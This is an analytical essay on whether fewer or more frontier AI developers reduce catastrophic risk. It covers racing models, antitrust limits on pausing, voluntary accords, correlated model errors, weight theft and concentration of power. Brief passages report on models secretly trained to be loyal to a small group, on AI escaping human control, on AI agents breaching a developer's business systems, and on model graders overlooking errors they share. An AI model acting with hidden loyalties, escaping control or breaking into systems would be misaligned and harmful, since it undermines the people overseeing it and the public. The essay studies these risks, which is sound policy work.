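*Racing to the Precipice*, an early paper on this question by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, adding teams or making them more hostile to one another can increase the chance of disaster.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

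They find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Suppose, as a simplification, that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed. If two firms spend $50 billion each, an extra $1 billion from one of them raises its chance by about half a percentage point. If ten firms spend $10 billion each, the same increase raises its chance by almost 0.9 points. A firm without rivals gains nothing from spending more, because its chance of winning is already 100%.

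The number of firms also determines whether a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above a critical number, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe harms every firm, including any that stayed out, so each may as well try to win. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $50 billion. The winner loses $40 billion on average, and each of the others loses $60 billion. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if one of them is going to build it, each would prefer to be the winner.

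This could help explain why some companies warn about the dangers of their own work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Anthropic may simply expect the benefits to outweigh the risks.

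Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that restricted compute could therefore increase the risk in an already concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

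### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much safety a developer would have to gain before it agreed to wait. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5 per cent of its compute to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between improving its AI models and serving customers.

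A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. Reaching a new level of capability early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, but going slowly gives safety research more time before models reach that level.

Gan adds up the risk in each month to get a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If one more month's delay by all N developers would reduce H by V, the same delay by only one of them would reduce it by V/N.

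The delay has two costs for that developer. It receives its income a month later, which costs it r, its monthly discount rate. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a head start matters: each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. The symbol π stands for the prize's share of everything the developers could gain, Π/(Π + NB). The developer accepts the delay only if

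V/N > r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. If a rule delayed every developer equally, the hurdle would be only r, because nobody's odds of winning would change and the developers together would take the whole reduction in hazard into account.

The table uses Gan's main assumptions. The discount rate is 0.25 per cent a month, and the prize is worth three times B. With κ at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies the odds by 2.5.

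| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on improving models | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With three developers, none would choose to wait unless a month's delay by all of them reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 73 per cent or less. Under a common rule, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. The same small reduction would be enough for a monopolist, because only r remains in the formula when N = 1.

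Most of the racing hurdle comes from competition for the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points when there are three developers. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only its own share of the hazard, and discounting adds 0.25.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing developers would put half their compute into improving their models. The figures for three developers are therefore assumptions, and the model predicts only how those figures would change with more or fewer competitors.

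The benefit of slowing down is much smaller if the starting probability of catastrophe is 25 per cent. A common rule then reduces the risk to about 4 per cent, and the racing hurdle for three developers is 1.7 per cent a month. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent, though Gan expects the risk in a full-speed takeoff to be higher than general estimates. If the starting probability is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ fits the assumed behaviour, because developers would race faster than assumed even without a prize.

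The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff, so four racing developers in it stop serving customers altogether, which no real company could afford.

Another assumption is that adding a developer doesn't add any danger by itself. At a given speed, the total hazard is the same for two developers as for four, and each accounts for an equal part of it. Gan also considers the case where each new developer brings its own hazard, equal to a third of the three-developer total. The hurdle is then

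3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

This gives 7.5 per cent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Adding competitors beyond three no longer makes each developer race harder. Total risk still rises in all of Gan's calculations, which go up to five developers, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

In Gan's model, each developer keeps its own compute when the number of developers changes, so the model fits a developer closing better than it fits a merger. But if a developer closes, others can still use its chips. Anthropic, for instance, now rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX and can use it to go faster. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assumes a fixed pool of resources, which is closer to a merger but poorly describes an industry whose compute quadrupled in a year. Both models predict that fewer competitors would take more care, but neither result comes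 from data on real developers.

### When two firms race or pause

Developers in these models make one choice and stick to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead study two firms that can respond to each other at any time by speeding up, slowing down or pausing. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' full speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

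A firm's profits grow at a rate of α as its own capability improves and shrink at a rate of β as its rival's does. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β. If both go only as fast as safety research, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk. Going slowly together is therefore at least as profitable as racing together when

hazard of racing ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If racing would increase both firms' profits by 4 per cent a year and going slowly would increase them by 2 per cent, the hazard of racing would have to be at least 2 per cent a year for the firms to do as well by going slowly.

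The firms race if the hazard is low and restrain themselves if it is high. At intermediate levels of hazard, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Two firms can therefore get stuck in a race even though both would earn more by slowing down. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

Restraint doesn't always slow both firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, a firm that has fallen behind keeps racing. The leader goes a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for either that research or its rival to catch up.

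Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. If a firm can secretly use a new model in-house for several months, it can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms need to be open about their internal capabilities. In an earlier model by Armstrong and his co-authors, however, teams that knew more about each other took greater risks. This disagreement matters for oversight because inspectors can help enforce restraint only if developers' rivals learn what they find.

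Two competitors therefore won't necessarily be cautious. The firms in this model also care only about their own profits, so the risk of a disaster that mainly harmed other people would restrain them less.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple two-player race. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each additional round.

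The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was higher, and that their general attitudes to risk would help to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players copied their opponents' Unsafe choices. In the fullest versions of the analysis, such a choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round.

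The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead was in the opposite direction.

The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions failed, so other experiments need to confirm them. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks against three rivals than against one. The setback also affected only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

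If falling behind makes developers reckless, how careful they are depends on the gaps between them as well as their number. A merger that left one strong developer and one struggling follower might make the follower less careful.

### Rivals who reward safety

Competition can also encourage safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research group describes as a rough note, points out that developers have reasons to look for faults in competitors' models. They may publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and they can win customers with safer products if customers want safety and can recognise it.

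Customers will likely pay more for some kinds of safety than for others. A company whose AI agent might delete its files has a good reason to choose a more reliable one, but less reason to pay extra for a model that would refuse to help a stranger make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are spread among many people, delayed or hard to trace. Gan's model leaves out even customers' demand for reliability, because it holds safety effort fixed and counts no benefit to developers from serving customers.

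Rivals also make comparison possible. If the only frontier developer told a regulator that no model could resist a certain attack, the regulator would have no competitor's model to test. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, as Felstead (2025) describes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The tests covered only public models, so they couldn't reveal problems in unreleased ones.

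A developer may also copy a rival's safety measures to avoid looking worse. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors about a month after Anthropic gave METR's staff similar access, although OpenAI may already have been planning the move.

These examples suggest that going from two competitors to one could do more harm than going from five to four. Gan's formula implies the opposite, because only a monopolist has no incentive to race. The formula leaves out whether anyone would notice if the monopolist became careless.

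### One Western project

Some proposals would combine all Western work on AGI in a single project, probably with close ties to the US government. Forethought's best guess is that this would do more harm than good, but it stresses that the answer is very uncertain.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies. The benefit might be modest, because teams within the project could still compete and governments could instead limit racing by regulating separate companies.

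The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western compute in one project could extend the West's lead, which would give the project more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by combining its own developers, trying harder to steal the project's models or even blockading Taiwan. The project could also become bureaucratic. If its supporters had promised it would beat China, its leaders might find it politically difficult to stop.

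Gan's model covers only domestic developers, but the same calculation can be applied to competition with China. If one Western and one Chinese project competed on the same terms as Gan's developers, the hurdle would be 5.0 per cent a month, twenty times the hurdle under a common rule.

Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate too much power. Fewer organisations would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models to the rest of the world. A small group could more easily use it to seize control of the government, perhaps by secretly training its models to be loyal to that group.

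The project's founders could require it to sell access and open itself to scrutiny, but Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project became very powerful. Unlike a company with competitors, the project would not need to sell good products to survive, so it might later abandon the rules.

Whether the benefits of a single project justify the danger of concentrating power depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put that risk below 10 per cent. Someone who thought it was much higher might accept more concentration of power if they were confident that a single project would reduce the risk.

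Other designs are less extreme. Forethought suggests a central project that does only pre-training and safety testing, then shares near-frontier models with several companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, a central body could require separate developers to get its approval before training a much more capable model. UChicago Harris describes a publicly supported project that would put safety before speed and encourage private developers to do the same.

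### A common rule instead of a merger

In Gan's model, going from three developers to two reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. Keeping all three under a common rule reduces it to 6 per cent, or to 47 per cent if the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months. When all developers slow down together, none falls behind, so the number of competitors matters much less.

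The 6 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a real rule would achieve, because it depends on developers spending almost none of their compute on improving their models for more than five years. Gan chose the rule that would be best for the developers, without counting what customers would lose by waiting or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

A voluntary promise by one developer has far less effect. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of compute they spend on improving models from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that a convincing promise will lead competitors to slow down too.

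According to Gan, the response depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers. When the developers are nearly level, a small amount of restraint by one makes its rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the inequality goes the other way. With two developers, any prize is large enough to make the rival slow down. With four, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times B. One developer's good example is therefore more likely to spread when there are few competitors.

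A common rule also needs enforcement, because each developer could gain by secretly breaking it. Enforcement may be easier with few developers, and a developer is more likely to accept a limit if it trusts the regulator to catch rivals who cheat.

Gan finds that developers would also stop racing if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, developers would keep some research private or publish it late. Publication would also help foreign competitors and let followers reproduce dangerous capabilities sooner.

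### What antitrust law allows

Developers that agreed on a common rule might break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without considering its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

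Felstead applies these standards to coordinated pausing, a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model shows dangerous capabilities in a test, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. The table lists four ways to arrange this.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
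| Developers sign a contract to pause if one of their models fails a test | High, because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output |
| Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any of their models fails | Uncertain, though objective tests by an independent auditor might persuade a court to use the rule of reason |
| A law requires developers to pause | None |

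An agreement to pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason, since a lower risk of catastrophe isn't obviously a benefit to competition. An agreement on prices would be even riskier legally. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree not to undercut each other so that both can afford safety research, an agreement a court could treat as illegal *per se*.

Uncertainty about the law can discourage even harmless cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination they would allow.

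A merged company wouldn't have this problem, because it could pause all its work without making an agreement. But the authorities would presume that a merger between two of the largest developers harmed competition, at least if they defined the market narrowly. Current law therefore makes both mergers and private agreements difficult, but governments can still impose a common rule.

### The White House Accord

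President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with leaders of the chip designer Nvidia and five developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor then assesses the controls, and a committee of the company's board oversees the process.

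The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. A law firm that Gan cites warned that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, but the accord doesn't restrict what the companies develop or sell.

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and allows for laws later. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

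Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it leaves every developer free to choose its own speed. The accord could still reduce risk by getting developers to do more safety research. If all three developers in the model raised the share of compute they use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, about as much as if one developer were removed. The probability would fall further if the developers didn't respond by raising the share they use to improve their models from 50 to 75 per cent.

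The model doesn't measure how well audits work. A good auditor might find a fault that would otherwise cause a disaster, however fast the developer is moving. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so competitors and customers may never learn which company is more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures remain effective over time.

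### Proposals to slow the frontier

Amodei had called earlier that month for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

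Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

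These are mostly limits Anthropic has placed on itself, and the effect of the training delay may be very small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It could still be useful if it led other developers to do the same.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed something closer to a common rule. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and nobody could pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The proposal resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger comes from letting capability get ahead of safety.

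The limits would need a measure of capability that everyone trusts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

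Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) by publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text.

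The proposal could also face the legal problem Felstead identified, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop better products until they had met certain conditions. A law that set the same limits would avoid that problem, as would an antitrust waiver of the kind Amodei has requested, but neither would bind developers in China.

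## What a concentrated industry makes fragile

Even if all developers slowed down together, someone could still steal a model, or a developer could go bankrupt. Having more developers makes some of these failures more dangerous and others less so.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined a single point of failure as a part whose failure disrupts the whole system. It warned that a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt several industries at once, but found no established method for estimating how far the damage would spread. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, services affecting billions of people in healthcare, finance and education relied on a small number of models. Wider adoption had also created more places where something could go wrong.

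### One failure or all of them

With an any-failure risk, one developer's failure is enough to cause a disaster. A terrorist group that wants a dangerous model can steal a copy from the least careful developer, however well the others guard theirs. With an all-failure risk, harm comes only if every supplier fails. For example, a hospital that can switch between five models loses its AI service only if all five stop working.

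If each of N developers has a probability p of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, then

chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − p)^N

chance that all fail = p^N

With a single developer that has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one developer fails and the chance that all fail are both 2 per cent. With five such developers, if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails rises to 9.6 per cent, while the chance that all five fail drops to about 3 in a billion. To bring the chance of any failure back to 2 per cent, each of the five would have to cut its own chance of failing to 0.4 per cent.

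### What developers share

Three in a billion is far too low an estimate, because developers have a lot in common. The next table splits each developer's 2 per cent risk into an independent part and a part from a shared cause that makes all five fail together.

| Part of each developer's risk that comes from a shared cause | At least one of five fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.0000003% |
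| One-tenth | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Half | 5.9% | 1% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

If each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance of failure, and a tenth of that risk comes from a shared cause, the chance that all five fail together is about 0.2 per cent. That is about 600,000 times higher than if their failures were independent. The chance that at least one fails is slightly lower than it would be under independence, because more of the failures happen at the same time. Adding another five developers exposed to the same shared cause would leave the chance that all of them fail together at about 0.2 per cent.

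*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that because few organisations can afford to train the best models, many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar models and share the same weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines the use of AI to write and check software, notes that even separate developers train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models, and test their models in the same ways.

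Frontier AI developers also rely on the same chip manufacturer, TSMC. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled at least two-thirds of the world's cloud computing.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas they would have matched 33 per cent of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, which 349 models answered, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

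Using another company's model helped only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first set, and 7 points more often in the second, after allowing for accuracy and, where known, design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. It also found that a model grading other models' answers gives higher marks to those that make mistakes similar to its own. An overseer who uses one developer's model to check another's may therefore miss the errors they share.

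Comparing models two at a time can't show how often they all fail together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and each pair has exactly one of those questions in common. If it is the same question for every pair, all three models fail on it. If it is a different question for each pair, every question is answered correctly by at least one model.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted joint failures directly. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong. That is 5.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 8 per cent), whereas an estimate based on correlations between pairs of models gave only about 2 per cent. Some of the 17 problems may have been too hard for any current model, so these failures do not necessarily indicate a shared flaw. Either way, a customer could not have got the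 right answer to them by switching to another model in the study.

A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent models. If N models have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model that forecast the same events had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.1, ten would be worth about five.

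Some pairs of models are much more independent than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured errors on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. By the formula, Claude and Gemini together count as 1.8 independent models, while an average pair of the other eight counts as 1.05. Claude and Gemini were also the most accurate, which doesn't fit the trend Kim and Goel found.

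Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify in advance pairs of models that fail independently. They compressed the answers of 38 models and measured how much space they saved by compressing two models' answers together, since a larger saving means the texts share more patterns. On a separate set of tests, pairs with few shared patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with many, though even the most different pairs agreed more than chance would predict. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers were almost no help in finding independent pairs.

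All these results depend on how much agreement is expected by chance. Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that measured excess agreement varies with this baseline and with the models and questions the researcher includes. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, for example, even unrelated models will often choose it, so random guessing is the wrong baseline. Tieman and Markou adjusted for this by using the other models' answers to each question, and still found excess agreement.

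Mistakes on test questions are also only indirect evidence about disasters. They are enough to rule out the assumption that five developers provide five independent chances of avoiding a failure, but not to determine which row of the table is closest to the truth.

### A flaw in a widely used model

If every bank and hospital uses the same model, a serious flaw in it can harm them all at once. If each developer has a 2 per cent chance of such a flaw each year, an average of 2 per cent of customers will be affected each year, whether one developer serves them all or five serve equal shares. But with five, most failures affect only a fifth of the customers, which is much better if patients can go to another hospital while theirs recovers.

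A nationwide breakdown is mainly a risk if all the models fail together, and having more developers reduces that risk if their models have different flaws. Results from software engineering suggest a limited benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites one experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their failures were independent.

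Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation shows how correlated errors can affect one person. They had 20 models rank job applicants and assumed that each employer would interview the top quarter of its list. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the difference isn't all error. But when one model underrates an applicant, other models are more likely to do the same, so applying to more employers helps less than it would if the errors were independent.

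Shared models can do harm even when they don't malfunction. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each would have used alone.

Having more developers doesn't help customers who all choose the same one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that a financial company can't see how many others depend on the same model, and can't remove that shared dependence through its own controls. Britain responded to the concentration of cloud computing with a Critical Third Parties regime for suppliers on which much of the financial sector relies. By July 2026, observers expected it to cover major AI providers as well.

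Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready, but they should not give both models access to everything. An attacker who wants a bank's files needs a flaw in only one of the models that can read them.

### Stolen weights

Theft of model weights is the clearest example of a risk where one failure at any developer is enough to cause the harm, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. If each developer has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year, an industry with one developer has an 18 per cent chance of at least one theft in a decade. With five developers, the chance is 64 per cent if thefts are independent. It is higher still if a thief can tell which developer is least secure.

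Theft becomes more likely as more developers hold a model with a dangerous capability, unless each has much better security than a sole developer would. Theft is most harmful in the few months before someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because after that anyone can download one.

An incident in October 2026 gives some idea of how attackers might begin. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes AI agents getting in through third-party software. The agents belonged to Cathedral, a security start-up, which reported the problem to Anthropic. The agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

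Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited set of internal information, but said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and that it had blocked the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications.

The incident is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to steal weights, but better evidence that developers can share a vulnerability. If several use the same sales software, one flaw could give an attacker a way into all of them. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone.

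How much a thief would gain is disputed. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of America's classified systems within hours during a test. A US official confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). But more than 100 security experts and executives wrote that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they are right, a thief could do much of the same damage with other models.

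### When a supplier stops

The experts wrote to protest a government order. That month the Trump administration told Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers, but said the government's concern about a possible security problem didn't justify such steps.

Customers who can switch developers lose access to AI models only if every developer's models become unavailable. Many of the letter's signatories already used other models for security work, but they still objected to losing some of the best tools for defence. Having more developers protects customers from a dispute like this only if rivals have good enough models and spare chips. When chips are scarce, a rival may be unable to take on millions of new customers in a week.

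Having more developers helps much less when the failure is at a cloud company. Suppose five developers rent all their chips from two clouds, and each cloud has an independent 2 per cent chance of a long outage during the same critical period. The chance that both clouds are down is 0.04 per cent, more than 100,000 times the chance that five fully independent developers, each with a 2 per cent risk, would all fail. A sixth developer would reduce that risk if it had its own data centre, but not if it rented from the same two clouds.

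In a contract dispute, unlike an outage, a cloud company can cut off one developer and keep serving the others. Developers can limit both risks by renting from several cloud companies, if they can move their work quickly and the other companies have spare capacity.

A stoppage at a chip factory would affect every developer, but more slowly. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so chatbots would still answer questions. Developers could not add chips or replace old ones, and those that owned the most would gain an advantage. Only more factories or a large stock of spare chips would reduce this risk.

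### A developer that can't pay its debts

Bankruptcy is another risk that leaves customers without a supplier only if every developer fails. If one developer goes bankrupt, another company can buy its weights and chips or offer a competing model. This is easier when there are several healthy developers.

A single bankruptcy might cause serious trouble for lenders. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that this makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another.

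The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Not all of the $4 trillion is for AI. Much of the industry's borrowing goes through separate companies that depend on leases and guarantees, so investors may struggle to tell who would bear a loss. If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased chips and data centres, for example, Broadcom, Google and several groups of lenders could all lose money.

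Dividing the same debt among more developers would make each bankruptcy smaller. It would help less if customers spent less on AI than investors expected, because every developer's income would fall at once. The Bank said the financing commitments could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell. Having more developers could also increase the total debt if each borrowed for its own research.

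The financial system has coped so far. The Nasdaq stock market lost more than $4 trillion of its value in one week in November before partly recovering, and the Bank saw only limited effects on other markets. The Bank also judged British banks to be resilient, but it warned about what a more severe shock could do.

### Insiders with a decisive capability

Even a secure and solvent developer can be dangerous if the people who control it misuse its models. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* raised the possibility that a few companies or governments could use general-purpose AI for manipulation, censorship and control. A few insiders might be able to do this alone if a model could do the work of the employees, officials or soldiers whose cooperation they would otherwise need.

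More developers mean more groups of insiders who might try this, but also more rivals who might stop them. Suppose insiders at each developer have a 2 per cent chance of attempting to seize power, and a fraction s of attempts succeed despite the rivals. With N developers, the chance of a successful attempt is roughly

N × 2% × s

A single developer has no rivals to stop it, so if nobody else could either, the chance of a successful attempt would be 2 per cent. Having N developers is safer only if s, the share of attempts that succeed despite rivals, is less than 1/N. With five developers, rivals would have to defeat more than four out of five attempts.

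Rival developers might be able to stop insiders at another company if their own models were nearly as good, since their AI could help expose or block the insiders' AI. They would be less likely to stop a developer that had secretly built a much stronger model. The argument for having several developers therefore depends on how close their models are in capability and how much they know about one another. Courts, employees and governments can also stop insiders, so rivals matter more when these other checks are less likely to work.

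### Suppliers who can refuse

Some people who want to slow dangerous AI development would accept a single developer, as long as other companies controlled its supplies. A developer needs chips, data centres and software. If a different company controls each of these and the developer has no other supplier, any one of those companies can hold up a project it considers reckless.

Here the any-failure formula works in favour of safety. If each of five essential suppliers has a 30 per cent chance of refusing to support a dangerous project, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 83 per cent. If one company owns the whole supply chain, the chance is only 30 per cent because there is only one decision.

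The true figure for separate suppliers is probably well below 83 per cent. They all earn money from AI, so they have similar reasons to keep selling. A supplier also has to know what the developer is doing, but a cloud company may see only how many chips its customer is using. A chip maker that stops deliveries can't switch off the chips it has already sold, unless someone has built in a way to do so.

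A supplier's refusal to serve a developer is most effective when the developer has only one possible supplier, but an accidental outage also does the most damage then. If the developer can choose among ten cloud companies, neither a fire at one of them nor a refusal by one of them matters much. A government that encouraged more suppliers to improve reliability would therefore weaken this check on developers, and might need legal powers over the suppliers to replace it.

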